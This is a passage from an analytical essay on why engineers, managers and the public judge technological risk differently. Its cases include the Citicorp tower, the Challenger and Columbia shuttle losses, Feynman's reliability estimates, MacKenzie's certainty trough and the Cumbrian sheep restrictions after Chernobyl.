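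However, he did not tell the people in danger, and the secret lasted almost 17 years. Citicorp's announcement mentioned some extra welding and gave the impression that nobody was at risk. A strike had closed the city's main newspapers, which made questions less likely. City officials knew the truth, but office workers and neighbours did not, so they could not decide for themselves whether to stay away on a windy day.

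In the encyclopaedia entry *Engineering and ethics*, Davis (1998) notes that many questions in engineering ethics depend on what "public", "safety" and "paramount" mean in the codes. He adds that honesty can require engineers to volunteer information as well as to avoid false statements. LeMessurier and his advisers seem to have understood their duty as making the building safe, which they did, and they could argue that an announcement would have caused panic. But they failed if their duty included letting people judge a risk to their own lives, a criticism the architecture professor Eugene Kremer made in 2002. He also objected that the secrecy kept other engineers from learning from the mistake, which is how Petroski says engineers improve.

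This case supports only limited conclusions. Like Gioia's, the story depends heavily on its main character, who told it many years later and appears in a good light. LeMessurier also ran his own firm, so he did not face the conflict between independence and loyalty that Layton saw in salaried engineers. A junior employee with the same sense of duty might have reported the fault to a manager and heard nothing more. The case may also be unrepresentative, because engineers who found such faults and stayed silent do not appear in textbooks.

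Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have reanalysed the wind loads with modern methods and concluded that diagonal winds were probably not the threat that LeMessurier thought. If they are right, he may have repaired a building that did not need it. He would then have misjudged the risk in 1978, but he would have been no less honest about what he believed.

Gioia and LeMessurier both saw themselves as responsible people but differed on what they were responsible for. Gioia's job was to apply a recall standard consistently, and he looked for cases that met it. LeMessurier believed that he answered to society for the whole building, so he checked it against a wind that the code did not require him to consider. Even so, this belief did not lead him to warn the people who worked there. Two memoirs and a survey without a comparison group make it plausible that engineers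 notice more danger when their profession gives them a broader duty, but they cannot show how often this happens.

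## The case that everyone gets used to danger

Dennis Gioia stopped waking at night to worry about Ford's drivers, and he put this down partly to his job. But people who have never designed anything also get used to danger, including smokers, commuters and families who live below a dam. If everyone does this, engineers and outsiders may disagree partly because they have lived with a danger for different lengths of time. A newcomer, whether engineer or outsider, might then judge the danger better than someone who has lived with it for years.

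The normalisation of danger happens when any group, including the public, stops noticing a hazard that has not shrunk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one form of it, the "normalisation of deviance", in which a group gradually accepts results that it would once have treated as warnings under its own standards. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a history of the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

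### Five years of damaged seals

Each shuttle launched with two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built from stacked steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases. The second ring was a backup for the first, and putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from both. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, says that neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring.

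The joint caused trouble before it flew. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing rocket, and the metal around the rings bent apart instead of closing up. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, wanted a redesign. In a January 1979 memo, they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and warned that the second ring could lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause serious problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

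The first damage in flight came on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981. Over the next four years NASA and Thiokol repeatedly found damage, explained it, changed something or set a limit, and flew again.

| Flight | Damage found | Explanation | Grounds for flying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mission, November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into one ring | Holes in the putty had let through a jet of gas | NASA did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
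| 41-B, February 1984 | Two rings eroded | The same | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas got past rings in both boosters and heated a backup ring | Unusual cold had made this more likely | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | A weak leak test had let the putty hide a faulty ring | A stronger leak test, plus a formal bar on launching that NASA waived before every flight |

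The people involved did substantial engineering work at each step, and some of their explanations were correct. But one of their remedies made the damage more common. To make sure the putty was not hiding a leak, they raised the air pressure in the leak test, and the extra pressure blew more holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between cases, compared with more than half of the flights after the pressure went up. Witnesses from both organisations told the commission they had known the test could do this.

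The limit on damage also rose, from none in the original standard to 0.090 inches by 1984. When the nozzle ring lost nearly twice that much, Thiokol and NASA decided that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed properly. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the commission that the margin was wide because a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst damage in a joint between cases had been 0.053 inches. A commission official pointed out that the earlier flight reviews had compared a possible loss of 0.090 inches with a tested loss of 0.095, a margin of about 5%.

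Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, rejected the idea that the rings had a safety margin in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eaten only a third of the way to the centre of a ring, and a ring failed only when cut all the way to the centre. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its designers never meant the beam to crack.

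### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before *Challenger*'s last launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida would fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. The coldest earlier launch had been 51-C, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, 34 people at three sites joined the telephone conference that followed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the call from their testimony.

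Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had examined the damaged rings, explained that cold rubber is stiff. He later compared the problem to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. In tests the previous year, rubber at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The backup ring could be relied on to seal only in about the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. Robert Lund, speaking for the engineers, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

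NASA's managers found weaknesses in this argument. Gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Thiokol was also using data it had used to support earlier launches. Boisjoly, when asked, said he couldn't put a number on the danger. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy seems to have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

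Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers and stopped when he realised he was not getting through. Four managers then settled the matter among themselves, and Lund, one of the four, changed his mind. When the company came back on the line and recommended a launch, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

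Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to satisfy Marshall that its rockets were ready. On this occasion, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly also noticed that the burden of proof had been reversed, but Lund said he did not realise it until days afterwards. The burden of proof had also favoured the makers of leaded petrol in 1925, when their critics had to prove harm.

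When *Challenger* took off the next morning, the joints were at about 31°F. Gas escaped through one of them, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### Vaughan and the rules

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, from the commission's report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". She spent most of a decade studying the records, including 122,000 pages of NASA material and 160 interviews from the investigation. Aerossurance quotes her conclusion that the supposed violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules!"

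At NASA, a waiver was a formal procedure for flying with a known exception that involved signatures and a written justification. Some commissioners took the word to mean that a manager had ignored a requirement. Mulloy testified that the launch had broken none of NASA's launch criteria. He was right in a narrow sense, because NASA had never written a criterion for joint temperature.

Vaughan gave three causes for the disaster. The first was the normalisation of deviance, in which each decision to fly with some damage became a precedent for the next. The second was pressure from budgets and the launch schedule, which managers and engineers both treated as an ordinary part of the job. The third was "structural secrecy", her term for the way reports lost detail as they moved up the organisation, so that no one had all the information. If she is right, dismissing the managers would have achieved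 little, because their successors would have learned to think the same way.

The commission blamed particular people more directly. It found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission as finding that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. In 1999 the sociologist Charles Perrow made a related criticism of Vaughan, arguing that she had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power.

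The critics have a good argument from the records, which show that some engineers were becoming more alarmed, the opposite of normalisation. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!", and by December he was telling fellow engineers that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He admitted to the commission that he had not told the right people.

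The other argument is that NASA did break some of its rules. The commission found that the bar on launching should have been reported to the programme's managers in Houston, who never heard of it. Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. Thiokol had asked for the closure although nobody had repaired the joint. Brian Russell of Thiokol told the commission's chairman that he had proposed it because he was asked to.

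Vaughan's account explains very well how NASA came to fly with damaged seals in 1985, but it is less convincing about the night before the Challenger launch. Extreme cold was a new danger, the engineers recognised it, and managers overruled them. But the earlier history had weakened the engineers' position, because they were asking NASA to delay the launch over a kind of damage that their company had repeatedly called acceptable, after 24 flights had returned safely.

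### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle in a similar way. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris from the external fuel tank to strike it, but pieces of the tank's insulating foam came off on most flights. Technicians repaired the marks, and managers came to regard the foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying shuttles.

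On 16 January 2003, another piece of foam struck the left wing of *Columbia* about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but NASA's managers dropped the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as *Columbia* returned to Earth, and all seven people aboard died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers had once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. This supports Vaughan, because the habit that produced the faulty booster joint remained after NASA had redesigned the joint and most of the managers had changed. Vaughan had warned in the final chapter of her 1996 book that budget cuts and production were again becoming NASA's priorities.

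But *Columbia* also fits the view that managers override their engineers. The people who wanted photographs had not got used to the foam strike, and people with more authority turned them down. The board's agreement with Vaughan was not an independent test of her theory, because she was first an expert witness and then a researcher who developed the board's chapters on organisational causes. Her account did persuade some insiders. She told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA lunch after the report came out, one woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

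### What the undamaged flights showed

Thiokol's engineers had been right about the cold, but the discussion left out evidence that could have supported them. The commission found that the managers had compared the temperatures of only those flights with damaged rings. Seven flights had damage in the joints between cases, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no obvious pattern in the temperatures.

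The pattern appears when the 16 undamaged flights are added, all of which took off at 66°F or above. One other flight is left out because its boosters sank. All four flights below 66°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference and the seven cases of damage had fallen at random among the 23 flights, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest flights would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

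Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, analyzed the risk more fully in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which fits a curve to the chance of an event. In their model, the logarithm of the odds of damage to a given ring is 5.085 − 0.1156*t*, where *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Each ring's chance of damage is about 5% at 70°F and about 82% at 31°F, so at the lower temperature five of the six main rings in these joints would probably be damaged.

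Damage to a ring did not always mean disaster, because the backup might hold. Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic leak was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

The model extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, so these figures are rough. The model also came after everyone knew to look at temperature, and Aerossurance notes that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place on the night. But comparing damaged with undamaged flights needs no special mathematics, and it would have given the engineers a much better answer when NASA mentioned the flight at 75°F.

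If the true risk was near 13%, *Challenger* would probably have returned safely. NASA would then have had a successful launch at 31°F, and the next engineer who worried about cold weather would have had to explain away that success.

### One in 100 and one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the high figures and managers the very low ones. He observed that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

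NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about one loss per 68 missions. If the engineers' figure had been correct throughout, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been about 39%. With the managers' figure, it would have been about one in a million.

The engineers were therefore much closer, but they may have been optimistic too. Late in the programme, NASA's safety analysts used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of earlier missions. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If these estimates are right, an engineer who said 1 in 100 in 1985 underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, and the first 24 flights had only about an 8% chance of all succeeding. The analysts, however, could include dangers that only later flights and accidents had revealed.

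Engineers also disagreed among themselves. Feynman reports that engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's three main engines, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of engine failure. Engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 missions. That record makes 2 in 100 look too high, but it doesn't show which of the other estimates is most accurate.

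The engines followed the same pattern as the O-rings. At first, NASA certified engines for a given period only if sample engines ran twice that long without failure. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in one of the fuel pumps began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit. It then decided that only a broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Later tests found cracks after 1,150 seconds.

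Feynman found no such decline in the shuttle's flight software. After the programmers had checked their own work, a separate team tested it as a suspicious customer would. There had been only about six errors at that stage, and everyone treated each one as very serious and traced its origin. The programmers worked for the same agency with the same launch schedule, so getting used to danger was not inevitable at NASA. However, some managers had recently suggested cutting the tests, which no longer seemed necessary to them.

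### How success wears down vigilance

Organisations are often tempted to cut tests because nothing has gone wrong. In *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, the sociologist Freudenburg (1992) calls the result the "atrophy of vigilance" and argues that risk analysts should allow for it when they estimate the chance of an accident. Freudenburg thinks it will happen even in organisations that care about safety. People get bored with watching for something that never comes. Managers who need to save money protect the organisation's main purpose, which is almost never safety. Nobody can point to the accidents that a safety department has prevented, so its work looks unnecessary until an accident happens.

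His main example is the *Exxon Valdez*. By March 1989, more than 8,000 tankers had sailed in and out of Valdez, Alaska, over about twelve years without a catastrophe. The Coast Guard had cut its radar staff there from 60 to 36 and reduced the radar's power, and the oil companies' emergency team had been disbanded. Then the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef that was marked on its charts and by a flashing light, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil.

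Even after 8,000 safe trips, the danger could still have been serious. If one trip in 3,000 ended in disaster, the port could expect a disaster every four or five years, but it would still have had about a 7% chance of completing 8,000 trips without one.

Freudenburg also shows how warnings can get lost even when no one hides them. He supposes that what a supervisor knows about a problem has a correlation of 0.7 with what the specialist below knows, where 1 would be a perfect match. After two steps up the hierarchy the correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and after seven it is 0.08. NASA's flight reviews rose through three steps from the contractor to the top, which would give a correlation of 0.34. The calculation also assumes that each step loses information independently. The loss may be greater in practice, because people are especially reluctant to pass on bad news, particularly when fixing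 the problem would delay a goal everyone is working towards.

His cases are all organisations that had accidents, so they cannot show how often vigilance fades. He mentions research on aircraft carriers, whose crews seem to avoid mistakes because the work requires their constant attention. After the spill, local fishermen mounted the most effective early response. They had no contingency plan, and they found floating barriers in Norway to protect the fish hatcheries. They were outsiders, but they also depended on the fish, and nobody had given them a reason to think the danger was under control.

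### Unusual weather, climate charts and car fumes

Writers who think the public gets used to danger often tell a false story about a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays and dies in water that warms slowly. A healthy frog tries to escape as the water becomes uncomfortably warm, and one dropped into boiling water is usually too badly injured to jump. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs sat still in slowly heated water after he had removed their brains.

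People may get used to slow change. Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues tested this in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies* (2019). They took more than two billion Twitter posts that Americans wrote between 2014 and 2016 and counted how many in each county, each week, were about the weather. They compared those counts with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year.

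People wrote more about the weather when the temperature was unusual, but the increase was smaller if recent years had been unusual in the same way. The researchers estimated that people judge what is normal mainly by the weather of two to eight years earlier. A summer that would have seemed extraordinary two generations ago may therefore draw little comment after a few similar ones.

People might have stopped mentioning the heat because they had learned to cope with it. To check, the researchers used software that rates the mood of a text. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative, even where people had stopped remarking on them, so the discomfort had apparently not gone away. Twitter users are younger than the average American, and people who no longer chat about the heat may still worry about the climate. The study is good evidence of what people find worth mentioning,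 but only indirect evidence of how dangerous they think it is.

How a trend is presented also affects how seriously people take it. In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed people one of two graphs of the same warming in a town over several decades. Some saw the average winter temperature rising gradually, while others saw whether the local lake had frozen each winter, with frozen winters becoming rarer.

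Across the main experiments, with 799 participants, those who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the lake-data group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time. Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no data made people see a sudden shift where there was only a steady trend.

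This partly explains why slow harm is easy to miss, since a gradual line has no sudden change to alarm people. It does not show people getting used to anything, because each participant looked at the graphs in one sitting. It also does not show that the more worried group judged better, because that group was reacting partly to a jump that had not happened. Someone could use the same method to exaggerate a harmless trend.

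In *Motonormativity* (2023), Ian Walker, Alan Tapp and Adrian Davis studied attitudes to driving, a danger that most people have lived with all their lives. They surveyed 2,157 adults in the United Kingdom, randomly giving each person either statements about driving or matching statements with a few words changed. Among those asked about smoking, 75% agreed that people should not smoke in highly populated places where others have to breathe the fumes. Only 17% of the other group agreed with the same statement about driving and car fumes.

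Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two versions, so the gap of 58 percentage points must come from the wording and not from differences between the groups. Walker and his colleagues attribute it to an unconscious bias in favour of cars, but this interpretation is less certain. A respondent could reasonably reply that a city needs vans and buses but not cigarettes, which is a version of the argument that nearly everyone benefits from driving. The survey was also done only once, so it can't show that people used to mind exhaust and then stopped.

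Smoking offers some evidence that people's acceptance of a danger can change. In the 1960s British people smoked in cinemas, on trains and in offices, and many of those who objected kept quiet. The smoke was no less harmful then. If being used to it kept people from minding it, research and new laws later undid that effect.

### Telling adaptation from normalisation

Getting used to a danger is often reasonable. Flying was more dangerous in the 1970s than it is now, so today's passengers are right to be calmer. This is adaptation, in which people worry less because the hazard has shrunk, whereas in normalisation they worry less even though it hasn't. The two can feel identical to the people involved, because in both cases they remember being frightened and then finding that nothing happened.

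To tell adaptation from normalisation, someone has to measure the hazard independently of how people feel about it. If the harm per flight, per mile or per hot day has fallen along with the alarm, people have adapted. The fall should also have an identifiable cause, such as a new part or a medical treatment. If the harm has stayed the same or grown while the alarm has fallen, people have normalised the danger.

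American heat deaths pass this test. Alan Barreca and colleagues found in 2016 that the extra deaths caused by a very hot day had fallen by about three-quarters over the twentieth century, mostly after 1960, and that home air conditioning explained nearly all of the fall. The American Twitter users do not clearly pass it, because their posts still showed discomfort. Both findings can be true, since air conditioning may keep people alive in a heatwave without making them comfortable.

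| Case | Alarm | Measure of the hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle O-rings, 1981–85 | Managers accepted more damage | Damage became more frequent | Normalisation |
| Deaths on hot days in the United States | Heat became less frightening | Extra deaths fell by about three-quarters | Adaptation |
| Unusual temperatures on Twitter | People remarked on them less | Mood stayed as negative as before | Probably normalisation |

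Road deaths in Great Britain fell from about 7,800 in 1972 to about 1,600 in 2023, although traffic more than doubled. Seat belts, better cars and drink-driving laws account for much of the fall, so drivers' calm about crashes is partly justified. Exhaust has also become cleaner, but health officials still attribute tens of thousands of early deaths a year to air pollution, some of it from traffic, so ignoring the fumes can be a mistake.

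The test is hardest to apply where disasters are rare, since a long run of safe flights looks the same in both cases. Engineers can then count lesser signs of trouble, such as scorched O-rings or cracked blades, as long as they keep the original definition of trouble. NASA had counted its scorched O-rings carefully, but according to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so he never received the reports that should have alerted him.

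## The case that confidence depends on closeness to the work

Arnold Aldrich and the engineers who examined the shuttle's burnt O-rings worked on the same programme, but the engineers were closer to the hardware. According to the fourth view of disagreements about risk, this distance affects how confident people are, and those at a middle distance are the most confident.

### The shape of the certainty trough

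In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) uses a curve to describe how trust in a technology varies with knowledge of it. He had developed the idea in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of how engineers learned to guide nuclear missiles. He considers it natural but oversimplified to expect that people who know a technology intimately will trust it most and that people who know nothing about it will fear it.

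The curve plots doubt on the vertical axis against distance from the work on the horizontal axis. The makers, who design the device, test it and interpret the results, are on the left, and their doubt is fairly high. People who are committed to the technology but only use the makers' findings, such as programme managers and military planners, are in the middle, and their doubt is low. People who distrust the institutions behind the technology or support a rival to it are on the right, and their doubt is high again. The curve therefore falls and then rises, forming a trough. The axes have no units, so the curve predicts which group doubts most and least, but not by how much.

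The trough does not fit a simple contrast between insiders and outsiders. Guidance engineers and their managers are both insiders, since the same programme pays them, yet the curve shows managers with the least doubt and engineers with much more. An engineer may have roughly as many doubts as a protester, though probably not the same ones.

### How a missile gets its accuracy figure

The missiles that MacKenzie studied steer by inertial guidance. Instruments on board measure the missile's acceleration, and a computer uses the measurements to work out its speed and position. The engines burn for only a few minutes and the warhead then coasts, so a small early error becomes a large one. On a flight of 10,000 kilometres, the missile is travelling at about 7,200 metres per second when the engines stop. If its speed is wrong by one metre per second at that point, it will miss by about six kilometres.

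Military planners summed up a missile's accuracy in a single number, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. Nobody could measure that number under wartime conditions. The United States tested its missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific to Kwajalein Atoll, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, so engineers had to calculate how a missile that did well on one route would do on the other.

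Suppose half the test warheads land within 200 metres of the target. If an error in the gravity map shifts the whole pattern by 300 metres on the Arctic route, only about one in six will land that close. A planner who sees the 200-metre figure cannot tell that it depends on the map.

The guidance engineers knew about such assumptions because making them was part of their job. They could trust the missile and still list what might be wrong with it. Planners and officials further away tended to treat the accuracy figure as a fact. Doubt was higher again among people who had reasons to dislike missiles. Senator Barry Goldwater, who wanted the air force to keep its bombers, said in 1964 that American long-range missiles were not dependable. In the early 1980s critics of the nuclear build-up argued that nobody could rely on a precise strike over an untested route. Goldwater was also a general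 in the air force reserve, so the doubters at the right of the curve are not necessarily ignorant.

MacKenzie's evidence comes from documents and interviews. In Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, he recalls that people in the nuclear weapons complex worked under secrecy rules with harsh criminal penalties and took a risk by talking to him. Engineers who took that risk may have been more open about their doubts than their colleagues were. Gusterson's weapons designers grew surer of their control with every successful test, so they fit the left side of the curve badly.

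### How doubts get left behind

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, describe a pattern similar to the trough and call it "distance lends enchantment". When scientists disagree, the few who do the relevant experiments constantly hear one another's objections and are slow to become certain. Scientists in other fields become certain sooner because they learn about the dispute from journals and colleagues, which simplify it.

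Users also have to act. A government either imposes a carbon tax or does not, and once it has chosen, officials have little use for the remaining doubts. The same is true of a manager who must decide whether to approve a launch.

People who watch tennis or cricket on television may trust Hawk-Eye more than its makers do. The system, which Collins and Evans analyse in *You cannot be serious!* (2008), follows the ball with several cameras, and a computer fills in the path between frames. A ball at 90 miles per hour moves about 40 centimetres between the frames of a camera that takes 100 pictures a second. In cricket the system also projects where the ball would have gone if it had not hit the batsman's leg. Viewers see a smooth animation of the ball hitting or missing the wicket, with no margin of error. Collins and Evans want broadcasters to show the margin, which would give viewers some of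 the makers' doubt.

Managers may also discount the doubts that engineers do express. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that organisations usually decide whom to believe by role, and treat software developers as authorities on how a system behaves. A developer might warn that the way a program stores temporary copies of data endangers the privacy of vulnerable users. Colleagues may accept the technical point but consider the judgement about people to be outside the developer's job.

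### Climate modellers and the left side of the curve

The trough assumes that makers see the weak points in their own work. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe describes this attitude in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* (2019): "The more you know about models, the less you trust them." The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that this attitude was not universal.

For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who dealt with them. The modellers built general circulation models, which divide the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculate how heat, air and water move between them. Clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. Lahsen found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. For instance, a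 scientist who works daily with measurements of real clouds may notice an error that the formula's author no longer looks for.

Lahsen's finding lowers the left side of the curve. If makers grow so attached to their work that they doubt it as little as their managers do, the trough becomes a slope, with doubt starting low and rising with distance from the work. That is the ordinary contrast between confident insiders and doubtful outsiders, which MacKenzie had tried to replace. Lahsen found such attachment only sometimes and only among some makers, so her evidence does not go that far, but it does show that people who build a thing can fail to see its faults.

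Lahsen also questioned whether anyone can place people along the graph's horizontal axis. Different groups build different parts of a climate model, and the person who writes the cloud formulas uses an ocean model that somebody else wrote. That person may doubt the cloud formulas but trust the ocean model, and so occupy two positions on the curve.

Modellers can also become too confident by comparing their models' results. They often take agreement between models as a sign that the models are right, but Pirtle and Meyer (2010) observed that the value of this agreement depends on how independent the models are, and that the climate literature had not addressed their independence. If ten independent models each have a 30% chance of containing a certain error, the chance that all ten contain it is about 6 in a million. That chance rises to 30% if the relevant code in all ten came from one earlier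 model.

Makers also differ among themselves. Bock and Pfenninger-Lee (2025) surveyed more than 160 experts on energy models and found two broad types. Some saw a model as an approximation of objective reality, while others thought its results depended on the modeller's values and choices. A single point for "makers" on the curve would fall between these groups and might describe neither.

Overconfident modellers can still be right. Quanta Magazine's *A 3D Model of Earth* (2025) reports that climate scientists' predictions are coming true, and that the same observations have exposed shortcomings in the models, which researchers are now trying to fix to improve regional forecasts. Lahsen reads the trough as a claim that makers are the best judges of their own accuracy. Her study is stronger evidence against that claim than against the weaker claim that makers have more doubts.

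### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

When a danger comes from far away, people may be close to it in more than one way. A week after the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, heavy rain brought radioactive caesium down on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government assured people that there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and expected the ban to last three weeks.

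Part of that forecast was correct. A lamb grazing on clean grass loses half its caesium within about three weeks, which would bring 1,500 becquerels down to 750. Robertson (2016) describes how moving sheep to clean pasture later became routine for this reason, and how officials marked animals over the limit with green paint.

The ministry's scientists wrongly assumed that the caesium would bind to the soil and stay out of the grass's roots, as it does in clay. But the high pastures of Cumbria lie on acid, peaty soil. According to the Food Standards Agency, caesium passed easily from this soil into the grass and accumulated in the sheep. A lamb that gets rid of caesium but keeps eating more may never fall below the limit.

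At their widest, the restrictions covered nearly 10,000 British farms and about four million sheep. *Chernobyl lamb ban still in force 21 years on* (grough, 2007) reported that nine Cumbrian farms with 11,500 sheep were still restricted. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last controls in June 2012. On the worst-affected farms, a ban forecast to last three weeks had lasted almost 26 years.

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied the farmers' side in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Officials advised them to keep their lambs in the valleys, where the grass was cleaner, but the farmers knew that the valley fields were small and that they would need the grass later in the year. Officials also suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said hill sheep would not eat. Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a clay mineral spread on the ground would bind the caesium.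 The farmers warned that sheep used to the open hill would lose condition in a pen and spoil the comparison, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

The farmers' knowledge could have improved the remedies, but it probably would not have corrected the forecast. They knew their hills were peaty, but they do not seem to have known how caesium behaves in peat. Many also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials replied that its chemical signature indicated that it came from Chernobyl. Wynne reports that scientists later attributed about half of it to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

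Wynne concluded that people's trust in scientific advice depends on their relationships with the institutions that give it. The ministry lost trust by making confident claims that turned out to be wrong. In *The science of the lambs*, Collins and Pinch quote a local farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

Officials did become more careful. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1988), the government said it was avoiding premature predictions until research on upland ecosystems was complete. It also rejected a claim in a landowners' report because the claim rested on a study of silty American soil, which was not relevant to upland peat. This time outsiders had made much the same mistake as the ministry had in 1986.

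On the question of soil, the ministry's scientists were users of research, not its makers. They relied on a result from other people's work and had forgotten that it held only for clay. That puts them at the bottom of the trough, which fits their confident forecast. The farmers were far from the laboratory but close to the sheep and the hills, so a single measure of distance cannot describe them.

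### Which outsiders know enough

Collins and Evans disagree with the many readers who took Wynne's study to show that the public has scientific expertise. They see the farmers as a small group of specialists without certificates, rather than as laypeople. The farmers had "contributory expertise", which means enough skill to add to the science itself. They lacked "interactional expertise", which means enough knowledge to talk usefully with the people who do the science, and the scientists seemed unwilling to learn anything about sheep farming. It would have been enough for one side to learn the other's language. AIDS activists in San Francisco learned the language of researchers, who then let them into discussions about how to test treatments.

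Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate expertise from the right to be heard. Just before the Chernobyl accident, a group of London financiers buys the Cumbrian farms as a weekend retreat and hires the farmers to run them. The financiers now own the sheep, so they have a political right to object to the ban, but they know nothing about how sheep behave on a hill. The farmers still have all the relevant expertise. By the same reasoning, the transport staff in Austin, who had months of video, had some expertise on how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. A parent who had only read about the violations lacked that expertise but had every right to object to the danger.

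A science degree does not help much in judging technological risk. Collins and Evans treat scientists outside the relevant specialism as members of the public, because those scientists also know the subject only from simplified accounts.

Some of their cases favour a smaller group of judges. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a speeding train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask. They also noticed that the wheels had been removed from the flask's wagon. Those wheels might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

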